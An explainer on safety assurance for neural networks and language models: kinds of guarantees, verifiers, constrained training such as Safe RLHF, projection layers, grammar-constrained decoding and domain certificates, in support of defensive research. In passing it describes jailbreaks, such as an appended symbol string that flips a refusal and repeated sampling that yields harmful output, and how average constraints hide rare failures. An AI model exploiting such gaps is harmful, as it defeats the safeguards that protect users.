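# Assuring that deployed neural networks satisfy safety constraints over unbounded inputs

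## What is being assured, for which inputs, and how strongly

Assuring the safety of a neural network means giving good reason to believe that it will meet stated conditions on its behaviour once in use. For example, a collision-avoidance system must never output a turn toward the other aircraft, and a chatbot must never reveal a private address. Developers can train and test the network only on a finite set of examples, but users will supply inputs outside that set. A developer who calls a system "verified" may therefore mean that it has a mathematical proof covering a narrow range of inputs, or that it had a low failure rate in a few thousand random tests.

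### Networks, constraints and judges

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It maps one list of numbers to another, which *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) writes as N: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ. A collision-avoidance network, for example, might take in the distance, bearing and speed of another aircraft and return a score for each possible manoeuvre. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts to lower the network's average error on examples. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) attribute part of the safety problem to this averaging, because a model can do well on average and still produce highly undesirable outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

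A language model is a neural network that works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list (the vocabulary). A token of English text is about four characters long, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability for each possible next token. To produce a response, software samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats this until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 make a response of probability 0.02. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can yield a harmless response on one run and a harmful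 one on another. Software can also pick the most probable token at every step, which removes this randomness.

A constraint is a stated condition that a model's behaviour must meet. The aircraft network must not give "turn left" the highest score when the other aircraft is on the left, and this constraint translates easily into mathematics. A constraint such as "never help with fraud" has no such translation. Xue (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, attributes this difficulty to the ambiguity of the natural language people use to instruct these systems, and adds that verification is meaningless until someone has specified the correct behaviour.

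Developers use a judge to decide whether an output violates the constraint. The judge can be a rule, a classifier or a person, and it can be quite crude. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a verification method for language models, checks for privacy leaks by matching outputs against 3,294 email addresses. For toxic language, it uses a classifier that scores each text, with a cut-off of 0.5. The paper states that its guarantees hold only relative to the judge, so an insult that the classifier scores at 0.4 counts as compliant. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses separate notation for the judge's verdict and the true answer, and treats the rate at which they disagree as needing its own guarantee.

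### Two senses of "unbounded"

The input space is the set of all inputs a model could receive. For text, it is unbounded in two senses, which have different consequences.

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) defines the set of prompts as all finite sequences of tokens. This set is infinite because, in theory, a prompt can have any length.

A working model, however, has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) explains that when a text exceeds the window, the software cuts off or ignores the earlier parts. A model with a fixed window can therefore distinguish only finitely many inputs, but there are still far too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English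 words. A machine that tried a billion prompts a second for a century would test about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them.

Current systems go far beyond these figures. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-3.2 and 262,144 for Gemma-3. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model, gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens. Even with a vocabulary of only 100,000, the number of possible prompts of that length is a 1 followed by 4.6 million zeros. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but a developer cannot ignore them. Emde and colleagues illustrate the danger with a health chatbot that refuses a request for help with tax fraud, then complies when the user adds a short string of symbols.

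The difference between the infinite set and the finite one matters mostly in theory, where it affects whether any procedure could settle every question about a model. In practice, nobody can enumerate either. A proof can still cover a set too large to enumerate, just as one can prove that x² is never negative without trying every x. The aircraft network takes real numbers as inputs, for example, and a single proof can cover all the infinitely many values in an interval. Such a proof needs a set with a simple mathematical description, such as "all distances between 1 and 2 kilometres". The set of all prompts that a malicious user might write has no such description.

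### Four claims about the same model

Guarantees for neural networks come in four main forms. Consider a model without sampling, so that each input has one output. Let v(x) be 1 if the judge finds a violation in the output for input x, and 0 otherwise. Let X be the input space, R a region within it, and D the deployment distribution, which is the probability distribution of the inputs the model receives in use.

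The *every-input claim* asserts that v(x) = 0 for all x in X. The *region claim* asserts this only for x in R. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) writes a region claim as g(x, N(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region, where the formula g encodes the constraint. The *failure-probability claim* asserts that Pr[v(x) = 1] ≤ p when x is drawn from D. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates this probability.

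The *average claim* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score c(x) that is higher for worse outputs, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and states that the expected score E[c(x)] is at most some limit b. If the score can only be 0 or 1, its average is the failure probability, so the claim is equivalent to bounding that probability. The average of a graded score gives less information. A mean toxicity of 0.05 could come from a model that scores 0.05 on every prompt, or from one that scores 0 on 95% of prompts and 1 on the rest. The average still limits how common bad cases can be. By Markov's inequality, if scores are never negative and their average is at most b, then at most a share b/t of the inputs can score t or more. A mean of 0.05 therefore allows up to 10% of prompts to score 0.5 or higher.

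Now suppose that a chatbot violates its constraint on exactly one prompt, x*, and on no other.

| Claim | In symbols | Is it true of this chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | v(x) = 0 for all x in X | No |
| Region | v(x) = 0 for all x in R | Yes, unless R contains x* |
| Failure probability | Pr[v(x) = 1] ≤ p, with x from D | Yes, if x* arrives with probability p or less |
| Average | E[c(x)] ≤ b, with x from D | Yes, if the cost of x*, weighted by its probability, leaves the mean at or below b |

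Only the every-input claim is false regardless of circumstances. Suppose x* makes up one in ten billion incoming prompts and the developer has promised a failure probability of at most one in a million. The promise holds by a wide margin. Then somebody posts x* on a forum, and soon one prompt in a thousand is a copy of it. The model and the verdicts on the every-input and region claims are unchanged, but the failure probability is now a thousand times the promised limit. The average claim will probably still hold. For example, if the mean cost was 0.02 and the limit is 0.05, the new failures add only about 0.001.

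A change of this kind is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used for training or testing and those met in deployment. A certificate is a checked statement that a constraint holds for a stated set of inputs, or fails with at most a stated probability. Lamb and colleagues explicitly allow for distribution shift by limiting their certificate to one fixed combination of model weights, sampling procedure, system prompt and prompt distribution. A deployment change that alters the certified distribution requires a new calculation.

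Even a true claim about failure probability can give little assurance when a system is used many times. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 63% over a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day. At one failure per million queries, each billion queries would produce about a thousand failures.

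Some of these claims also imply others. If a network satisfies the constraint on every input, it satisfies it on every region, and its failure probability p is zero under any distribution. If it satisfies the constraint on one region, p is at most the chance that an input falls outside that region, so a proof for a region that holds 99.9% of real traffic gives p ≤ 0.001. Even a well-established low failure probability shows that a particular input is safe only if that input alone makes up more than p of the traffic.

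### What a verifier's answer is worth

Region claims usually come from a verifier, a program that takes a network, a region and a constraint and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when the constraint is violated. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated".

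Definitions of completeness differ. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a verifier is complete if it recognises every true property as true, so a program that always returned "holds" would qualify. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems* requires a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. This stricter definition is the useful one here. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, describes the usual trade-off between completeness and speed. All the methods it covers are sound, but some run faster by using a set of outputs larger than the true one, and these must sometimes return "unknown".

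For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because an unsound "holds" gives false reassurance, while an "unknown" warns the developer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) points out that a verifier that is sound in design may still have bugs in its implementation, which come to light when someone finds a violating input inside a region the verifier had declared safe.

### Which prompt arrives, and which response comes back

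If a language model samples its responses, v(x) no longer has a single value, because one prompt can give both compliant and violating responses. The per-prompt failure probability, q(x), replaces v(x) and is the chance that a randomly sampled response to the fixed prompt x violates the constraint. The prompt and the response are now both random, so the failure probability for one use of the model is the average of q(x) over the prompts in D.

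Two models can share that average and still fail in very different ways. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Both have an average failure probability of 1%. A user who sends model B the same request 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one violating response. Repeating a request to model A doesn't change the result, so the user must find one of the bad prompts. Jones and colleagues found that real models often resemble B in that many queries had small but non-zero values of q(x), below 0.01. These queries included attempted jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) that seemed to fail when tried once.

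Published figures differ in whether they treat the prompt, the response or both as random, so a reader has to check which. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs* varies only the prompt, because the model in that paper always outputs the most probable token. Nazeri and colleagues fix the prompt and bound q(x), so only the response varies. Lamb and colleagues use a single distribution over pairs of prompt and response. Nazeri and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Jones and colleagues, for focusing on the choice of prompt and neglecting the randomness of the response. That seems unfair to Jones and colleagues, whose method starts from q(x), although their forecasts do concern how its largest values grow as more prompts arrive.

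The value of q(x) depends on the sampling settings as well as the model. One of these settings, temperature, makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to the same prompt from the same model, they saw no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

Sampling also changes what we can reasonably claim about every input. For a model trained to avoid harmful output, q(x) may be tiny, but Nazeri and colleagues note that it is rarely exactly zero. The realistic claim is that q(x) ≤ ε for every prompt x, where ε is a small number. Whether the chatbot above "fails" on x* then depends on ε. If 1% of its responses to x* are violations, it meets the bound on x* for ε = 0.05 but not for ε = 0.001. Emde and colleagues use a related bound, in which no prompt can raise the probability of any single forbidden response above ε. In their example,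 a service answers 10 requests a second and its operator can tolerate one forbidden response a year, which requires an ε of about 10⁻⁹.

### Probability of failure and confidence in the bound

Since nobody can run every prompt, a developer usually estimates a failure probability from a random sample, which can be misleading. A confidence bound is a limit computed from random samples that is correct in at least a chosen share of repeated tests. In the statement "The failure probability is at most 1%, with 95% confidence", the 1% describes the model and the distribution of its inputs, while the 95% describes the test. If many teams each drew a fresh sample and computed a bound in the same way, at least 95% of them would get a correct one. The 95% does not mean that the model behaves well 95% of the time, and a team cannot tell from its own sample whether its bound is correct.

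Some bounds on a probability hold with certainty, so they need no confidence level. For a single prompt x, Wadhwa and colleagues' method, BEAVER, adds up the exact probabilities of the responses it has examined and counts the remaining probability as undecided. The resulting limits on q(x) are certain if the judge's verdicts are taken as given, but they are often too far apart to show whether a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if more than 10% of its response probability violated the constraint. Of 300 coding prompts for Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 103 as risky and 54 as safe, and left 143 unsettled.

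The researchers state a confidence level when they move from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. On their privacy test, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in the distribution were risky for each of five models. The 10% in the definition of "risky" refers to the chance of sampling particular responses, the 42% to the share of prompts in the distribution, and the 95% to the chance involved in drawing the 300 prompts they tested. When they required 99% confidence instead, the lower limits on the share of risky prompts in their tests fell by one or two percentage points, although the models and prompts were the same.

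## Constraints on average behaviour during training

Training already lowers an average, so a limit on average cost is the easiest of the four claims to build into it. The developer looks for parameters that minimise the network's average error while keeping its average cost at or below the limit. Standard training methods minimise a single quantity, so the developer has to include the limit in that quantity.

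### From a fixed penalty to an adjustable one

The simplest way to impose a constraint during training is to add a penalty to the objective. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and the task is to minimise (θ−2)² subject to θ ≤ 1. The constraint moves the best value of θ from 2 to 1, where the objective equals 1. A developer who uses a penalty with weight λ instead minimises (θ−2)² + λ(θ−1), which is smallest at θ = 2 − λ/2. A weight of 1 gives θ = 1.5, which violates the constraint, while a weight of 3 gives θ = 0.5, which satisfies it but raises the objective to 2.25. Only a weight of 2 gives the right answer, and in a real problem nobody knows that number beforehand. Penalising only violations, with λ·max(0, θ−1), gives θ = 1 for any weight of 2 or more, but the developer must still guess a weight that is large enough.

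Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, raise a second objection to fixed penalties. Classical learning theory can guarantee that a penalised objective that is low on the training data will also be low on new data. But that guarantee covers only the sum of the error and the penalty, so a low error can offset a high penalty.

The weight can instead change during training. The penalised sum is then called the Lagrangian, and λ its multiplier. Dual ascent alternates between training the model with λ held fixed and then replacing λ with max(0, λ + η × violation), where η is a step size and the violation is negative if the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The multiplier therefore rises while the model breaks the constraint and falls while it has room to spare. In the example, with η = 1 and λ starting at 0, the first step gives θ =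 2, a violation of 1. The multiplier rises to 1 and θ falls to 1.5, then to 1.25 and 1.125. Each round halves the remaining distance to λ = 2 and θ = 1.

The final multiplier also measures the rate at which the objective would fall as the limit rises. Relaxing the limit from 1 to 1.01 would lower the objective by about 0.02, which is the multiplier times the change in the limit.

In *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning*, Fioretto, Tran and colleagues (2020) applied this method to networks that predict settings for power grids and gas pipelines, where the constraints are physical and engineering limits such as voltage bounds. They updated the multipliers after each pass through the training data.

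### When no multiplier gives the right model

For any λ, the lowest value of the Lagrangian is at most the best objective that the constraint allows. If the two are equal at the best choice of λ, the problem has strong duality. The example above has strong duality because the lowest value, λ − λ²/4, peaks at 1 when λ = 2, and 1 is the best objective allowed. Convex problems, with bowl-shaped objectives and constraints, have strong duality as long as some solution satisfies the constraints with room to spare. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and a choice among just three models shows what can go wrong. Suppose the average cost must be at most 0.

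| Model | Average error | Average cost | Error + λ × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | λ |
| B | 10 | −1 | 10 − λ |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Model C is the best model that satisfies the constraint. However, the penalised sum is lowest for A when λ is below 5 and for B when λ is above 5. At λ = 5, A and B tie at 5 while C still scores 6, so no value of λ selects C. The duality gap is therefore 1. Dual ascent raises λ while A is selected and lowers it while B is selected, so it keeps switching between A, which violates the constraint, and B, which satisfies it but performs worse than C.

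Real networks behave similarly. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a classifier to predict reoffending under several fairness constraints. After its accuracy had settled, the classifier violated at least one constraint in 85% of the remaining iterations, so the developer could not stop at an arbitrary point and expect a compliant model. In theory, the developer could store the models from many iterations and pick one at random for each prediction, but storing them all is impractical. An even mix of A and B has an average error of 5 and an average cost of 0, but it would still use model A for half of all predictions.

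### What constrained learning theory promises

The gap in the table would vanish if a single model behaved like the even mix of A and B, with error 5 and cost 0. Large networks can come close to such blends, and Chamon and Ribeiro built a theory on this fact. They measure a network's richness by a number ν, where every function in some convex class (one that contains all blends of its members) lies within ν of a function the network can compute. They show that the network's limited richness reduces performance by at most (1 + Λ)Mν, where M limits how fast the losses change with the network's output and Λ is the total size of the multipliers. A larger network can reduce ν, but constraints that are hard to satisfy increase Λ.

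Chamon and Ribeiro call their guarantee "probably approximately correct constrained" (PACC) learning, or near-PACC when the richness term remains. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, the trained model's average error is within (1 + Λ)Mν + ε of the best that the constraints allow, and the model exceeds each average limit by at most ε. Limited richness therefore reduces accuracy but does not loosen the constraints.

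The number of examples required is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class of models can label in every possible way. If d were a billion and ε were 0.01, this would be about 10¹³ examples, multiplied by a constant. The bound explains why the method can work, but at that scale developers can't use it to decide how many examples to collect.

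The proof also assumes that the examples are independent draws from the distribution that the constraint refers to, and that some network satisfies the constraints with some margin. The losses must be convex in the network's output, but they need not be convex in its parameters. For the algorithm, Chamon and Ribeiro also assume that each round of training comes close to minimising the Lagrangian, which nobody can check for a large network.

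Later work removed some of these conditions. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, dropped the convexity of the losses for classification problems, under conditions on the data and the class of models. They proved that *some* minimiser of the Lagrangian at the final multiplier nearly satisfies the constraints. Other minimisers may not, as in the table, where A and B are both minimisers at λ = 5 but only B is allowed. Elenter and colleagues proved that the violation shrinks with ν for every minimiser, but they had to assume convex losses again, and a strongly convex objective.

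Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, changed the penalty instead. Their augmented Lagrangian adds the squared violation, multiplied by a second weight α. In the table, setting λ = 0 and α = 7 gives scores of 7 for A, 10 for B and 6 for C, so training now selects C. The ordinary multiplier is still useful. In the one-parameter example, a squared penalty with α = 7 leaves θ at 1.125, and adding a multiplier of 2 removes the remaining violation.

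With this change, Boero and colleagues prove strong duality without requiring a rich network, and the term containing ν disappears from the bound, so more data can bring the error as close as desired to the best allowed. The result requires smooth functions and a solution that meets technical conditions on its first and second derivatives, which the paper says researchers typically assume. Each step must still come close to the global minimum of a non-convex objective. In a small experiment on the reoffending data, the share of predictions that changed when the researchers switched a person's recorded gender fell from 7.6% to 1.5%.

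*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, August 2026) questions the earlier bounds because their proofs require conflicting properties of the class of models. Strong duality without convexity needs a class in which any two functions can be spliced, using one on some inputs and the other on the rest, but learning from a finite sample needs a class of limited complexity. Earlier papers used one fixed class for both purposes, which left an error that no amount of data could remove.

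Rahimi and colleagues instead use kernel methods, which build a function from weighted similarities to known examples, and let the class grow with the sample. The guarantee is then exact if a quantity they call the closure-realization gap is zero. This gap measures how far the constraint values suggested by the multipliers are from those that an actual solution achieves. Otherwise, an error the size of the gap remains. The theorem does not cover neural networks with a fixed architecture. Rahimi and colleagues also prove that, for their class, no single sample size is enough for every distribution, so a developer who does not know the distribution cannot say in advance how many examples will be enough.

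### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to score responses in line with those comparisons. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. For example, refusing to explain how to become a serial killer is harmless but doesn't do what the user asked.

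In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) modelled helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their annotators ranked each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled every response as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings. If two responses have rewards R₁ and R₂, the modelled probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(R₁−R₂)). They trained a cost model C in the same way on the harmlessness rankings, and used the safety labels to fix its zero point, so that a positive cost means a harmful response.

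The constraint that Dai and colleagues wanted was C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. They considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with an average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The prompt x comes from a training distribution, the response y comes from the model, and the developer chooses the margin d. A multiplier rises or falls with a running average of the cost.

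The experiments used Alpaca-7B, a small open model from 2023. After three rounds of training, the share of responses that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness ratings rose. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones performed worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations.

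The team measured these figures on its own evaluation prompts, not on traffic from a deployed chatbot. Some of the prompts came from its attempts to provoke harmful responses, and all the conversations were single-turn. The cost model from the last round also misclassified about one in seven test responses, so even a constraint that holds exactly under the cost model may not hold under human judgment.

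Most successors kept the average constraint but changed how it is enforced. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that handle images as well as text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) cites the memory and computation needed to train three separate models, and combines a multiplier with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Two other successors changed the constraint itself. HC-RLHF requires a limit that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of cost.

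### How a good average can hide severe failures

Suppose a chatbot's responses have a cost of −1 in 99% of cases and +50 in the other 1%. The average cost is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 50 = −0.49, which satisfies the constraint "average cost at most 0" even though one response in a hundred is severely harmful.

Costs below zero make this possible, because Markov's inequality applies only to scores that are never negative. If the lowest possible cost is −1, adding 1 to every cost and applying the inequality shows that an average of at most 0 allows no more than 1 in 51 responses to cost 50 or more. If the lowest possible cost is −10, the same calculation allows 1 in 6. The lower the costs that the cost model assigns to ordinary responses, the more often severe failures can occur while the average stays at or below 0.

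The margin d in Safe RLHF does not solve this. With a margin of 0.5, the chatbot above would not meet the constraint. But if its ordinary responses scored −2 instead of −1, its average would be −1.48, and it would meet the constraint despite having the same failures.

Averages are even less informative when there are several constraints. Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Everywhere Learning* that a model can meet every constraint on average without meeting all of them on any group of inputs. For instance, a chatbot might leak private data only in answers about code and use insulting language only in other conversations.

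### Limits on frequency and on the worst cases

In 2020, Fioretto and colleagues partly remedied this by counting only violations. If the penalty is max(0, c), a harmless response contributes 0 and cannot offset a harmful one. The chatbot above then has an average penalty of 0.5 and fails. However, the average is now exactly 0 only if no response ever violates the constraint, which is rarely achievable with random sampling. Once the developer allows a small positive average, rare severe failures can again go unnoticed among mild ones.

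A developer can instead limit the frequency of violations directly, for example by requiring that at most 0.5% of responses have a positive cost. This is a chance constraint, and the chatbot fails it because its rate is 1%. It uses the failure-probability claim as a training target. The constraint ignores severity, since a cost of 0.1 counts as much as a cost of 50. It is also awkward to train on. A small change in the parameters usually doesn't change which responses count as violations, so the measured frequency provides no useful gradient, and developers have to use a smoother substitute.

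Tail-risk constraints take severity into account. The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of cases. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that maximises the average reward over the worst share of responses to each prompt, rather than over all responses. The worst 5% of the example chatbot's responses have an average cost of (50 − 4)/5 = 9.2, so a CVaR limit of 0 would reject it. But a constraint with a given α can still miss rarer failures. If one response in 100,000 costs 50 and the rest cost −1, the worst 1% average about −0.95, and the model passes. A smaller α catches rarer failures but leaves fewer samples to learn from, since a batch of 1,000 responses contains only ten in its worst 1%.

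RAD, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), avoids choosing a single α by constraining the whole distribution of costs. For every threshold t, the new model's costs must exceed t no more often than a reference model's do. A model with 1% of its responses at cost 50 fails if the reference never reaches 50. If the reference also has 1% of its responses at that cost, the new model can pass, so the guarantee is only as good as the reference.

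### Constraints at every point

The strictest option requires the cost to stay within its limit on every input the data distribution can produce, apart from a set of probability zero. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero et al.) gives each training example its own multiplier, which grows where the constraint is hard to satisfy, so training concentrates on those examples.

A model can satisfy the constraint at every training example and still violate it elsewhere, and Boero and colleagues show how slowly this error can shrink as examples are added. Suppose θ must be no greater than x for every x between 0 and 1, and the objective is to bring θ as close to 1 as possible. The right answer is θ = 0, but a learner that sees only a sample will set θ to the smallest x in it. If the values are spread evenly, the error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N for N examples. If values near 0 are extremely rare,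 it can fall as slowly as 1/log N, to about 0.14 after a thousand examples and 0.07 after a million. The error could well fall this slowly when rare inputs determine whether a model is safe.

The paper's remedy is to cap the multipliers, which amounts to relaxing the constraint at the few examples where it is hardest to satisfy. This improves predictions on new data, but it is a concern for a safety constraint because those examples may be the dangerous ones.

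Pointwise training can still help a lot. Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a constraint, about 8% of its predictions on test data changed when they reversed the person's gender. With a pointwise constraint, fewer than 1% did. Some predictions still changed, so a condition imposed on every training example can still fail on new ones. The constraint also does not cover inputs that never occur in the data distribution, such as a jailbreak that nobody has written yet.

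Developers can extend the constraint to inputs near each training example by requiring the model to behave well under the worst small change to that example. Chamon and Ribeiro tested a related idea on pictures of clothing. An ordinary network classified 93.5% of the test pictures correctly, but none once an attack had altered each pixel by up to 0.04. They then used a weaker attack to generate altered pictures during training and limited the average error on those. The network became more robust but lost some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

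However, an attack is a search, so it can miss the worst change. Certified training instead uses a computed upper limit on the harm that any allowed change could do. Both approaches need a definition of "near". A maximum change per pixel is a reasonable definition for pictures, but in text a single added "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

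## Limits on output that hold for every input

The training methods above don't correct the network's output after deployment, so a model that satisfies a constraint on its training examples can still violate it on a new input. A developer can add a step after the network that corrects or blocks any output that breaks the constraint. If software can check the constraint from the output alone, this step works the same way for every input, and the developer can prove that it works without analysing the network. For example, if an insulin pump's software replaces every dose above 10 units with 10 units, the pump will never request more than 10, whatever the network outputs.

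### Projection layers

A projection layer is a final layer that moves a forbidden output to an allowed one and leaves allowed outputs unchanged. *Pinet* (2025) defines the new output as the nearest point in the allowed set. For a single linear constraint a·y ≤ b, where y is the list of output numbers and a·y is their weighted sum, the nearest allowed point is

y − a × max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the constraint is y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and the network's output is (3, 1). The weights are (1, 1), so ‖a‖² = 2. The sum is 4, which is 2 too high. The layer therefore subtracts (1, 1) × 2/2 = (1, 1) and returns (2, 0), which meets the limit exactly.

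The weights and the limit can depend on the input if software can compute them. For example, a developer might require the score for "turn right" to exceed the score for "turn left" by at least 0.1 when the other aircraft is on the left. If the network scores left at 5 and right at 3, the layer lowers left to 3.95 and raises right to 4.05, so "turn left" no longer has the highest score.

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) extended the formula to several constraints at once. Its layer measures how far each weighted sum falls outside its limits and combines these amounts into one correction. The correction moves each sum that is outside its limits exactly to the limit it violated and leaves the others unchanged. The layer is in place during training, so the network learns to produce outputs that work well after correction. Developers also don't have to adjust a penalty weight or multiplier.

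A layer that always returned the same allowed output would also satisfy the constraints, but it would be useless. Min and Azizan prove that if the plain network can approximate every function in some class, the network with their layer can still approximate every function in that class that satisfies the constraints.

In one experiment, networks learned a curve over inputs from −2 to 2 that had to avoid certain regions. The 50 training examples all lay between −1.2 and 1.2. HardNet never violated the constraints and had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network. A network trained with a penalty for violations had an error of 2.36, and its largest violation was slightly bigger than the plain network's. The penalty acted only at the training points, whereas HardNet's projection layer also acts on inputs unlike any in training.

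Min and Azizan also trained networks to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. HardNet satisfied the safety constraints throughout, at an average cost of 519. The penalised network had a lower cost, 480, but violated the constraints. A conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step also had no violations, at a cost of 948. HardNet's layer guarantees that the steering command satisfies an inequality, but this keeps the vehicle clear of the obstacles only if the equations of motion used to derive the inequality are correct. In the simulation, those equations were known.

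HardNet also requires the constraints to be linearly independent, so it cannot handle more two-sided constraints than the network has outputs. Suppose the limits are y₁ ≤ 1, y₂ ≤ 1 and y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, and the output is (2, 2). Applying HardNet's formula anyway, with a generalised matrix inverse, gives (2/3, 2/3), whose sum is still above 1. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its layer projects the output onto the boundaries of every small enough subset of the constraints, discards the results that violate any constraint, and keeps the one nearest to the original output. In the example, it can return (0.5, 0.5). However, the number of subsets grows quickly, reaching about a million with 20 constraints and at least 20 outputs.

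Both methods assume that at least one allowed output exists for every input. If two safety rules conflict for some input, no layer can satisfy both.

### Decoding restricted by a grammar

Text has no useful "nearest allowed point", but software can restrict it one token at a time. A grammar is a set of formal rules that determine which strings are valid, such as the rules of a programming language or of JSON, a common data format. At each step of grammar-constrained decoding, the software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid string, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, "no" 0.3 and "maybe" 0.6, the restriction raises "yes" to 0.25 and "no" to 0.75. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*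 (2026) defines the permitted tokens using only the grammar and the text generated so far, so the prompt can change the probabilities of these tokens but cannot make any other token permitted.

This still doesn't ensure that the response is complete. For instance, a model could keep opening brackets until it reached its length limit, and the final text would be invalid even though every token was permitted. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) address this in *Stay Within Your Bounds* by computing in advance an upper limit on how far each state of the grammar is from a valid ending. Their decoder uses these limits to drop continuations that might not finish within the length limit, so every string it outputs is valid.

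The restriction can also make responses worse. *GrammarRL* (2026) notes that each choice of token is local, and Özgü, Wu and Van den Broeck (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, show that this biases generation toward valid but inferior outputs. For example, suppose a model starts its response with A 90% of the time and with B 10%. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are. Without the restriction, about 8% of the model's valid responses start with A (0.009 out of 0.109). With token-by-token restriction, 90% do, because the software permits A without accounting for how rarely it leads to a valid response. Özgü and colleagues reduce the bias with a small correction to the token probabilities, trained in advance.

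A valid string can still have harmful content. For example, a record whose "answer" field contains instructions for fraud can satisfy the JSON rules. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) measures valid syntax separately from whether the generated code works, and code with valid syntax can still give wrong results. *ChopChop* (2025) goes beyond syntax to enforce conditions on a program's structure, but the developer must state these conditions formally.

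Grammars can control content if they leave the model very little freedom. If a developer writes a grammar that permits only 50 fixed, approved replies, no prompt can make the model produce anything else. The model could still choose the wrong reply, and it could no longer write anything new.

### Certificates for forbidden responses

Emde and colleagues developed domain certification to limit content while still allowing free text. It is meant for services with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that answers health questions. The developer defines a target domain of wanted responses and a forbidden set F of responses outside that domain that could cause harm or attract misuse. For this chatbot, tax-fraud advice belongs in F. A repetition of "The sky is blue" belongs in neither set, because nobody would gain or suffer from it.

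An *atomic certificate* covers one response y. It states that no prompt can make the model produce exactly y with a probability above ε_y:

L(y|x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x

A *domain certificate* applies a single limit ε to every response in F:

L(y|x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every y in F

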